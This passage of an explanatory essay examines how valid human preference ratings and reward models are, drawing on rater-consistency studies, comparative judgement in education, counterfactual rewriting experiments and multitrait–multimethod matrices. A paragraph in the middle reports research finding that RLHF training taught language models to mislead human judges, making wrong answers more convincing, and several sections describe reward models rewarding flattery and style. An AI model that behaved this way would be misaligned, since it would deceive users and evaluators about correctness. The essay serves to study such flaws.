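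All 44 cases were sampled because their ratings disagreed, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes is a share of inconsistent cases only. Estimating how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general would require knowing how many identical replies received similar ratings.

The sorting is also partly circular. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like counted as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or set tasks did. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as support for their categories, but they assigned the categories partly by type of content. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

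Some of the 44 cases may also show careless use of the slider rather than a change of mind over time. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model side by side, and a model that receives a thank-you may well produce the same reply twice. In other cases, the earlier conversation may have differed, and the same polite acknowledgement could reasonably get a lower rating after bad advice than after good advice.

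Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting ratings on 56.4% of the similar items they rated. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool. Their robustness checks count 43,933 pairs with similar prompts, of which 55% conflict, and the rate barely changes when they require identical prompts. Up to four models answered each opening prompt in PRISM, so many of these pairs may contain different replies to one prompt, which a consistent person would rate differently if one reply was better.

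### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

The second dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No participant rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which they judged to be equivalent. In one of those three, both prompts are requests for a way to push a nuclear reactor to a dangerous level by manipulating boron and overriding its safety systems. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. Across the three equivalent pairs, there were 281 pairs of ratings, of which 16.7% differed by more than 30 points and 70.8% by 15 or less.

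Two of the three pairs had similar rates of large differences but would affect a fitted score differently. On a pair about reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses, 22.2% of people rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3). Individual swings like these cancel out in a large panel. On the reactor pair, 24.2% of people gave ratings that far apart, but the averages also differed (79.6 and 64.7). Adding raters would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. The gap may be an effect of wording, or people may have seen a real difference between ignoring alarms to increase reactivity and suppressing shutdowns to maximise power. The third pair, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, produced few large differences, but almost everyone rated both prompts near zero.

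In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, but in 7.9% of cases people rated it more than 15 points lower than the other. For example, one person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and seven pairs cannot represent the range of what people ask language models. A follow-up survey had only 15 participants, two of whom (about 13%) were sensitive to wording.

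Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether inconsistent raters change the overall result. For this they grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (variance expected for random sets of her scores of the same size).

A low variance means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. This is a doubtful measure of consistency, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and PluriHarms deliberately covers the range from benign to dangerous. Someone who rates five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because each is worse than the last has a much higher variance than someone who rates them all 80.

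The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more lenient, rather than being random noise. The same pattern could arise if some raters carefully distinguish mild prompts from severe ones while others treat every prompt on an alarming theme as harmful.

To see how filtering raters affects labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority label of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of labels, but 17 of 150 prompts is 11.3%. Adding the two counts gives 28 of 150, or 18.7%, which is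 close to the headline figure. PluriHarms also contains an unusually large share of borderline prompts, and a modest shift in ratings will move many of those across 50. The flips don't show which labels are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

These results also do not carry over directly to comparisons. In PluriHarms people rated prompts, not responses, and in both datasets they gave each item a number. A person's numbers may drift while her choices stay the same. Suppose each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 15 points. The variation would reverse the order of two responses about 3% of the time if she sees them as 40 points apart, and about 41% of the time if she sees them as 5 points apart. So unstable ratings matter little when she compares a good response with a bad one, but a lot when she compares two similar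 ones. Kirk and colleagues found that scores for two replies from the same model were closer together than scores for replies from different models.

### Judges who agree with themselves but not with each other

Judges may pass every consistency check and still be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one judge may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could make the same choice every time she saw a pair, so repeating and rewording the comparisons would not reveal that the judges interpret the word differently. A developer would probably attribute their disagreement to noise or differences in taste.

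*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives figures that fit this description, though for similarity, not quality. People rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rerated some pairs with the responses in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. Agreement between people was much weaker. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The raters may have had stable but different ideas of what makes two texts mean the same thing. But a one-point change is not trivial on a five-point scale, so the raters may have been less stable than this suggests.

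Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance: an instrument should measure the same attribute in the same way in every group. For two groups of judges, the equation that splits a difference in strength into a part from quality and a part from everything else becomes

s_g(A) − s_g(B) = λ_g[q(A) − q(B)] + [m_g(A) − m_g(B)],

where the subscript g marks the group. Invariance requires λ_g and m_g to be the same for all groups. It fails more seriously if q itself stands for informativeness in one group and comfort in another. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, note that if translated questionnaires fail even the weakest form of invariance, scores from the two languages are not directly comparable. Comparisons do remove one common difference between groups. A harsh judge who would mark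 every response 20 points lower than her colleagues still makes the same choices, because the 20 points cancel.

Test designers look for failures of invariance by checking for differential item functioning, where people with the same ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. An arithmetic problem about cricket overs may be harder for pupils who have never watched cricket. To check for this, the designer takes pupils with the same total score, say 20 out of 30, and compares those who know cricket with those who don't. If 70% of the first group and 45% of the second solve the problem, it tests something besides arithmetic.

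A developer could adapt this to judges by fitting strengths to everyone's choices, selecting pairs in which one response is about one point stronger, and comparing the groups on those pairs. Suppose both groups choose the stronger response 73 times in 100 on most of the pairs. But when the stronger response is more informative and the weaker one is more comforting, the first group chooses the stronger one 88 times in 100 and the second group 50 times. The groups evidently respond differently to comfort, and the single strength is an average that describes neither group.

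The test needs enough pairs that both groups judge in the same way, since otherwise there is no common scale on which to match the groups. It also depends on comparing the right groups. In PluriHarms, features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance in harm ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when interactions between traits were included. Judges who understand "helpful" differently may not differ in age, education or politics. A developer could instead interview some judges about what they take the word to mean and group them by their answers.

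Even a clear result has two possible explanations. The second group may take "helpful" to mean comforting, or may understand the word as the others do but think comfort is more helpful. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each case. If people have different values, developers might train separate reward models for them, but if people read the question differently, developers should rewrite it. One way to tell is to ask both groups which response contains more of the information the user requested. If they no longer disagree, the word "helpful" probably caused the difference.

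### Essays scored by comparison

Schools and examination boards have faced many of the same problems with comparative judgement. Teachers read two essays at a time and decide which is better, and a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model turns their choices into a score for each essay. Researchers treat this score as a measure of writing quality, though Bramley and Wheadon (2015) more cautiously call it a measure of "perceived quality" in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*.

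They usually report a statistic called scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in the scores is real and how much is error from the limited number of comparisons:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores.

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.4, the reliability is 0.9. Published reliabilities are high. When teachers in the United Kingdom compared more than 55,000 pieces of writing by primary school pupils, the average reliability ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 across year groups. In a trial with 564 geography essays and 23 teachers and examiners, the reliability was 0.97.

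The highest reliability figures came from adaptive comparative judgement, in which software uses the results so far to pair essays of similar estimated quality. Bramley and Wheadon showed by simulation that this pairing can inflate reliability, and that values above 0.8 can arise from random data. An essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is then paired with other lucky winners, and in the model a win counts for more against an essay that has won often. The software rarely pairs the lucky essay with one rated far below it, so few later comparisons can correct the mistake.

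Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real English essays. The adaptive method gave a reliability of 0.97. The value was 0.82 (later revised to 0.84) when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, and 0.70 (later revised to 0.72) in a separate non-adaptive study. Yet the non-adaptive scores correlated slightly better than the adaptive ones with the marks that the principal examiner gave to the same essays and to other essays. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute that followed and the remedy that the software's developers devised. Reward model developers who use current scores to choose the next pairs for judges risk inflating reliability in the same way.

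High reliability also does not show what the strengths consist of. If a quarter of the variance in strength comes from quality and the rest from an unrelated feature such as handwriting, the scores can still have a reliability of 0.9, but their correlation with quality is then only 0.47 (the square root of 0.9 × 0.25).

For this reason researchers have compared the scores with other evidence. In a study of argumentative essays by American high school students, scores from comparisons had a reliability of about 0.89 and correlated at about 0.66 with marks based on a scoring guide. Error in both measures limits how high this correlation can be. If the marks had a reliability of 0.65, the maximum would be about 0.76, so the two methods would be measuring nearly the same thing. The examiner's marks for a different essay by the same student are more informative, because they cannot reflect the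 peculiarities of the essay that the teachers compared. In Austria, 27 teachers of English compared 300 scripts as wholes, compared them again on each criterion separately, and also rated them on a conventional scale.

Whitehouse also had judges write a note after every decision about what they had been thinking, and examined whether the features they mentioned were relevant to the quality of the essay and related to the existing marking criteria. Marije Lesterhuis and colleagues studied how assessors evaluate aspects of text quality, in a collection introduced by van Daal, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2022) in *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work*. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022) points out that a comparison leaves little trace of how the judge made it, so judges' notes are useful. But they can't settle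 why a judge preferred an essay, since she may write "clearer argument" about one she preferred for its neat paragraphs.

Developers of reward models could adopt most of this, and some of it would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a task of 10,000 judgments would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Few preference datasets include such repeats. Developers usually report how often a reward model predicts new choices. When those choices come from the same kind of judge as the training choices, this is closer to a measure of reliability than of validity.

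Even in education, the validation of comparative judgement has critics. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) dispute the idea that the method is inherently valid because it pools expert views. They also find that its advocates treat the psychology behind it superficially, including the claim that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time.

Experts can agree because they all see the same merits or because they have all learnt the same conventions. English teachers in one country have similar training and have marked to similar schemes, so they might all reward an essay that announces its argument in the opening paragraph. Their scores would be reliable and would predict marks for a pupil's other essays, because a pupil who has learnt to open an essay this way will do it again. Students who assessed one another's work without explicit criteria also reached acceptable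 reliability and validity, but they may have picked up the same conventions from their teachers.

An examination board may not mind if a panel of teachers agrees because of shared training, since the board partly wants to know whether pupils can write in the accepted way. A constructivist might say that good writing is just writing in the accepted way. That reply is much less convincing for an answer about the dose of a medicine, where a panel could agree on a confident style and be wrong about the dose. For essays, teachers trained in another tradition could compare the same essays, and other readers could take a test on what each essay said. If the second panel's judgments and the readers' test results both put the essays in roughly the same order as the first panel, shared training would be a poor explanation of the agreement.

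## Experiments that change a response and observe the score

If a panel overlooked a wrong dose of a medicine when choosing between responses, a reward model fitted to its choices may well fail to penalize the error. A developer can check by correcting only the dose and scoring the response again. On the causal definition of validity, the score should rise if it measures quality. If it measures only quality, changes that don't affect quality shouldn't affect the score.

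### Four versions of one response

Suppose response A gives the wrong dose in plain paragraphs. The developer writes three more versions. One corrects the dose, one adds headings and a firmer tone but keeps the wrong dose, and one makes both changes. She scores all four and subtracts the original's score from each of the other three. The table gives invented results for three reward models.

| Version of A | Score that measures quality | Score that tracks style | Score that mixes the two |
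|---|---|---|---|
| Dose corrected | +1.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Headings and firmer tone | 0 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Both changes | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

All three scores rise by 1.2 when both things change. Ordinary data mostly contain comparisons like this, because writers who get the facts right also tend to write tidy answers. Only the first two rows distinguish the reward models. The last row shows whether the two effects add up, which they might not if, for instance, a reward model raises its score for the right dose only when a heading draws attention to it.

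Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, came close to this design. They collected a correct and an incorrect response to each of 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, and produced each response in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with headings and bullet points. They checked the code with unit tests, the mathematics against known answers, and the facts in the chat responses with human annotators.

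In one of their examples, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

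Pairing every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In "easy" pairs the correct response has the longer or more formatted style, in "normal" pairs the styles match, and in "hard" pairs the incorrect response has the longer or more formatted style. Researchers still use these pairings, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a reward model that relies on content should have high accuracy on all three kinds. The next table shows how often three models gave the correct response the higher score. Random guessing would give 50%.

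| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

We can roughly compare the effects of correctness and style on one scale if we assume that correctness and the favoured style each add a fixed amount to a response's lead, and that the lead otherwise varies from pair to pair along a bell curve. Skywork's figures for easy and hard pairs then imply an effect of 0.57 standard deviations for correctness and 0.66 for style. These effects predict 72% on normal pairs, close to the observed 74.7%. For Nemotron, the effects are 0.52 for correctness and 0.36 for style. SOLAR, a chat model whose score comes from the probabilities it assigns to text, has a style effect of −0.16, so it slightly favours the plainer response.

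"Style" here includes length and detail. In the chat prompts, the short correct answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words), while the detailed incorrect ones average over 400. A user might reasonably prefer 400 tokens with one factual error to an error-free 40-token summary, so some of the "mistakes" on hard pairs are debatable. The objection is weaker for mathematics, where a wrong final answer makes the detail before it less useful. Skywork chose the correct solution in only 28.4% of the hard mathematics pairs.

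### Correlation and intervention

Many studies of reward models analyze existing responses without changing them. SEAL, a method whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Reward Modeling of Generative AI Systems* (2024), sorts response features into desired and undesired ones and regresses the reward scores on them. The result for each feature, its "feature imprint", estimates how strongly the reward model rewards it. The study found clear imprints of the desired features and a notable sensitivity to the undesired ones.

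A regression of this kind can separate accuracy from layout only if the researcher has labelled both and the data include enough well-formatted wrong answers and badly formatted right ones. The coefficient for a feature also includes the effect of anything unlabelled that usually occurs with it. SEAL's other main finding is that the reward models failed to match the human choices 26% of the time in the parts of the data where AI labellers disagreed with those choices. This figure is also hard to interpret, because many of the mismatches involved ambiguous entries, so either the reward models or the human choices could be wrong.

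*UNMASK* (2026) is further from an experiment, because it searches a benchmark for features that give away the preferred response and doesn't test a reward model. Among the safety prompts, the odds ratio linking apologetic refusals to the preferred response was as high as 161. This link may be appropriate, since the right reply to a dangerous request is often a refusal.

### Rewriting a response twice

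An experimenter who wants to change one feature of a response usually asks a language model to rewrite it, and the language model often changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in *RATE*. They tested whether a reward model's score depends on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which it presumably should not, and added typos to the reviews that started with one.

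One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and, without being asked, corrected the typos. The new version scored −5.6, which suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so comparing their scores shows the effect of the vowel alone, which is zero.

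Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), does this for every response in a dataset. Write y′ for the first rewrite, which reverses the attribute, and y″ for the second, which restores it. The effect of the attribute on the score is the average of

- r(y″) − r(y′) for responses that had the attribute to begin with, and
- r(y′) − r(y″) for responses that lacked it.

Reber and colleagues prove that this average is right in expectation under two assumptions. The rewriter's accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the attribute. In the experiment with vowels, the estimate from one rewrite fell further below zero as the researchers added typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

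They also print eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions, four long and four short, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Three ways of estimating the effect of length from these scores give different results.

| Method | Comparison | Estimated effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Long originals with short originals | 0.014 |
| One rewrite | Each original with its rewrite | 0.019 |
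| RATE | Each rewrite with its second rewrite | 0.002 |

Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show where the gap comes from. The score of a rambling answer about computer games, typed without capital letters, rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened the answer. The score fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened the answer again, so most of the gain came from tidying the text.

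On full datasets and several reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Earlier researchers, relying largely on correlations, had reported a strong bias towards long responses, and one company had designed a reward model to reduce it. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent bias came from the naive method, and that the redesigned model improved on its predecessor less than it had seemed to.

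RATE does not help when the accidental change reverses along with the intended one. One printed example lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed the phrase to "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the positive version and scored 0.109. The first rewrite probably made a true statement false, but the whole difference in score is included in RATE's estimate of the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, so experimenters have to read the rewrites and judge. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead includes one extra variable in its model to capture whatever different kinds of rewrite have in common.

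Another safeguard is to test the change in both directions. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model guess which behaviour made a reward model score one response above another. They then added the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. A guess passed if the first score rose and the second fell. A rewriter that always polishes the text would raise both scores, so a false guess could pass the first test but would fail the second.

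GPT-4o's guesses passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time across three reward models. After training on the outcomes of such tests, the best explainer for each reward model passed 41% to 48% of the time. So even a plausible explanation of a high score, from a strong language model that has read both texts, is more likely than not to fail when someone changes a response to test it.

### The same content in other words

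A developer who can't be sure of improving a response can often reword it and be reasonably confident that its quality hasn't changed. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs with known winners. Some changes were paraphrases by a language model, while others added quotation marks, typos or vacuous phrases, renamed variables in computer code, or put the prompt into a simple cipher. They mostly applied each change to both responses and checked whether the reward model still preferred the winner. Even if a change slightly harms the style of both responses, it should not alter which one is better.

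All ten reward models they tested lost accuracy, and some fell below 50% on the harsher changes. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always has its answer in a box and the incorrect one has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so part of its benchmark accuracy had come from recognising the box.

Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward models in three ways: the standard way, with paraphrases added to the training data, and with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. In every category, the standard model lost the most accuracy and the model with the penalty lost the least, so the table omits the model trained on added paraphrases.

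| Prompts | Standard: original | Standard: changed | With penalty: original | With penalty: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty made the scores more stable but somewhat reduced accuracy on the original texts. For the standard model, paraphrasing alone caused a drop of 4.9 to 11.8 points, and the average drop from the other changes was larger in every category except safety. A reward model may do badly on text in cipher only because it decodes ciphers poorly, so the paraphrase figures are better evidence about ordinary wording.

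Later work has varied the test. *DynaCF* (2026) strips formatting, verbosity or tone from the preferred response only, then records how much its score lead over the rejected response changes and whether the lead disappears. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses paraphrasing as one of three checks meant to rule out stylistic shortcuts as the explanation for reward models' success on its data. A good instrument must do more than pass such tests, because a reward model that gave every response the same score would pass them all. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a study of models that judge robots' movements, notes that a model's scores can stay stable under rewording and still be systematically wrong.

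Scores are harder to interpret when an experiment changes the prompt instead of the response, because scores on different prompts have no common zero. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a reward model gave the same response a systematically higher score when the prompt described a person as white or male. That gap need not mean anything by itself. But its size depended on which version of the prompt the response had been written for, because the reward model favoured responses tailored to the prompt it was given. Different zeros can't explain that preference, and it would teach a language model to answer people differently according to their race or sex.

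### Reward models that depart from their judges

A reward model may prefer the better-presented version of an answer because it learned its judges' preferences incorrectly, so that r differs from s. Or the judges may also prefer the better presentation, in which case r matches s but s differs from q. Showing the same edited pairs to people helps to distinguish these failures.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewriting to produce pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority vote with the preferences of four reward models. Averaged over the features, a reward model disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness and about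 15% for lists.

Even an ideal reward model would sometimes disagree with a small panel, although Bharadwaj and colleagues say it never would. Suppose people prefer a list to the same content in prose 65.5% of the time. A reward model that has learned this exactly scores the list 0.64 higher in every such pair. The majority of three people would choose the list only 72.5% of the time, so the model would disagree with the panel in 27.5% of pairs. Chance in a small panel cannot explain a disagreement rate above 50%, though. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models often gave the higher score to the version that people liked less.

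The reward models and the panel chose the flattering version at similar rates, about half the time for the panel, but they disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs. If both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 50%.

Part of this comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 human choices from the data used to train all four reward models, judges picked the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had it. Jargon in ordinary responses probably accompanies real expertise, and the models may have learned to reward the vocabulary. The researchers added jargon to otherwise similar answers without adding expertise.

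They then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had one of the features added. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, where the models had already matched human tastes. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

The problem has persisted after several such repairs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five strong reward models, including the best available, and still found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found a bias towards the styles of particular language models. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose possible biases and refine them step by step. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours responses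 with redundant spacing and responses with invented facts. The causal definition predicts that extra spaces will not change a score and that invented facts will lower it, so this reward model departs from both predictions.

### Judges who respond to style

Asking people about the edited pairs can uncover errors in how a reward model predicts its judges' preferences, but not faults that the judges share. To find those, the experimenter also needs to check the judges.

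In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo instructed language models to answer more or less assertively and asked people to mark the errors in the outputs. An answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived in it. They also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. In the notation of strengths, tone enters m directly and also distorts the judges' perception of q. Asking judges to attend to accuracy would therefore not fully remove the effect.

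In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human feedback in the usual way, using questions about long passages and programming problems. People then had a few minutes to decide whether each output was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers. Training made the outputs more convincing but did not make them correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs.

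Suppose a language model gets 50 of 100 answers right both before and after training, and judges accept 40 of the right answers each time. If they accept 20 of the wrong answers before training and 32 afterwards, approval rises from 60 to 72 while the number of correct answers stays the same. A fitted strength would also rise, as would the average score from a reward model that predicted approval perfectly. Giving the judges more time, or a way to run the programs, might remove the error.

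Bharadwaj and colleagues' human panel split about evenly on flattery and tended to dislike added vagueness, but it preferred lists, which the reward models also scored higher. In the training sample, too, judges chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when the other had no structure. It is unclear whether this preference is a bias, because a list of three health benefits is easier to scan than a sentence containing them.

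Many developers now replace human judges with language models, which have their own biases. In the same experiments, language models preferred the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested such judges on 600 research ideas, written plainly and in other styles. Changing the style altered 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty, compared with the ranking of the plain versions. Changing an idea's substance shifted its rank more (2.9 places) than changing its rhetoric (1.9), so the judges responded to both.

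### Responses whose quality nobody can certify

Every experiment that detected a fault shared by the judges relied on answers that somebody could check, for example by running a program's tests or reading the passage a question was about. Even *RM-Bench* lacks such answers for its safety prompts, where a refusal is the "correct" response to a harmful request because its designers adopted that rule.

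A user might ask whether she should move her father into a care home against his wishes, and an experimenter might rewrite the answer to give more weight to the father's autonomy. To test whether r measures quality, the experimenter needs to know whether the rewrite improved the answer. If she asks a panel, she finds out only whether r follows the panel's choices, and if she decides for herself, she finds out only whether r agrees with her own view. Reber and colleagues face a milder form of this problem with "helpfulness", where changing the rewriting instruction changes which attribute the experiment tests.

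Experimenters can still make changes that leave quality the same. Almost everyone would agree that redundant spaces or corrected typos don't change the advice about the father, so a score that moves with them is responding to something other than the advice. Experimenters can also still make changes that improve quality, but only to parts of the answer. If the answer misstates the law on consent, they can correct the law, keep the advice, and see whether the score rises. A score that responded only to the legal facts would pass this test, though it would not measure whether the advice was any good.

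## Agreement between reward models and with other measures

Nobody can certify that the advice about the father's care home is good, but a developer can check whether several measures of its quality agree. Suppose a reward model, a panel of social workers and a follow-up with families a year later all rank the same answers in the same order. The obvious explanation is that one attribute influences all three rankings. How strongly the agreement supports this explanation depends on what else the measures have in common.

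### Two attributes and two methods

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). In their terms, two measures show convergent validity if they are meant to measure the same attribute and do correlate. A measure shows discriminant validity if it correlates much less with measures of other attributes. A shyness questionnaire that agreed with teachers' ratings of shyness would have convergent validity, but it would lack discriminant validity if it agreed just as well with a vocabulary test.

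Two measures can also correlate because they use the same method. Someone who tends to agree with any statement will score high on two unrelated questionnaires. To see how much the method contributes, researchers measure at least two attributes by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait–multimethod matrix. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives ratings by parents, peers and teachers as examples of different methods.

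Here is an invented matrix for reward models. A developer trains one reward model on judges' choices of the more correct response and another, in the same way, on their choices of the more polite response. Experts rate the same responses for correctness and politeness. Scores on different prompts have no common zero, so the developer calculates the correlations within each prompt and then averages them across prompts. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated.

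| | Reward model: correctness | Reward model: politeness | Experts: correctness | Experts: politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: correctness | (0.80) | | | |
| Reward model: politeness | 0.29 | (0.80) | | |
| Experts: correctness | 0.64 | 0.13 | (0.80) | |
| Experts: politeness | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.29 | (0.80) |

This pattern supports the claim that the reward models measure what their names suggest. The correctness score agrees well with the experts on correctness (0.64) and hardly at all with the experts on politeness (0.13). A different developer might get this matrix:

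| | Reward model: correctness | Reward model: politeness | Experts: correctness | Experts: politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: correctness | (0.80) | | | |
| Reward model: politeness | 0.67 | (0.80) | | |
| Experts: correctness | 0.16 | 0.03 | (0.80) | |
| Experts: politeness | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.67 | (0.80) |

Her two reward models agree with each other far better than either agrees with the experts about its own attribute. The models probably share a bias that comes from the way she built them, such as giving long answers higher scores. The experts' ratings have a similar problem, since an expert who likes a response may rate it higher on every attribute.

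Campbell and Fiske's criteria distinguish the two cases. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists them for a study of ergonomic assessments. First, the reliabilities should be the highest figures in the matrix. Second, two measures of the same attribute should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither attribute nor method. Third, they should also correlate more strongly than measures of different attributes that use the same method. The second matrix meets the first criterion. It also meets the second, because 0.16 is more than 0.03, but fails the third, because 0.16 is less than 0.67.

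Both matrices come from one formula. Each measure is a·(attribute) + b·(method) + error, where every term except the error is scaled to a variance of 1, the two methods are unrelated, and the two attributes correlate at 0.2. Then

- the same attribute measured by different methods gives a²,
- different attributes measured by the same method give 0.2a² + b²,
- different attributes measured by different methods give 0.2a²,
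- the reliability is a² + b².

The first matrix has a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, and the second has these values swapped. The reliability is 0.80 in both, so a developer who looked only at reliability would have no reason to prefer the first pair of reward models. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for language models that act as judges. The judges scored 0.945 out of 1 for keeping their verdict when an edit left the relevant content alone, but only 0.319 for changing it when an edit altered that content.

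### Every possible one-word answer

Nobody seems to have filled in such a matrix for a set of leading reward models, but researchers have compared reward models with one another and with people. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) took ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench, and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That was about 128,000 answers for each reward model built on Meta's language model Llama 3, and about 256,000 for each one built on Google's Gemma 2.

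Two reward models from one developer differed quite a lot in what they scored highest and lowest. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder" near the top, while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model's went mostly to code fragments. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

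To compare the reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and say which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 items. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, τ was 0.55 between two reward models, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, or about 65% of pairs.

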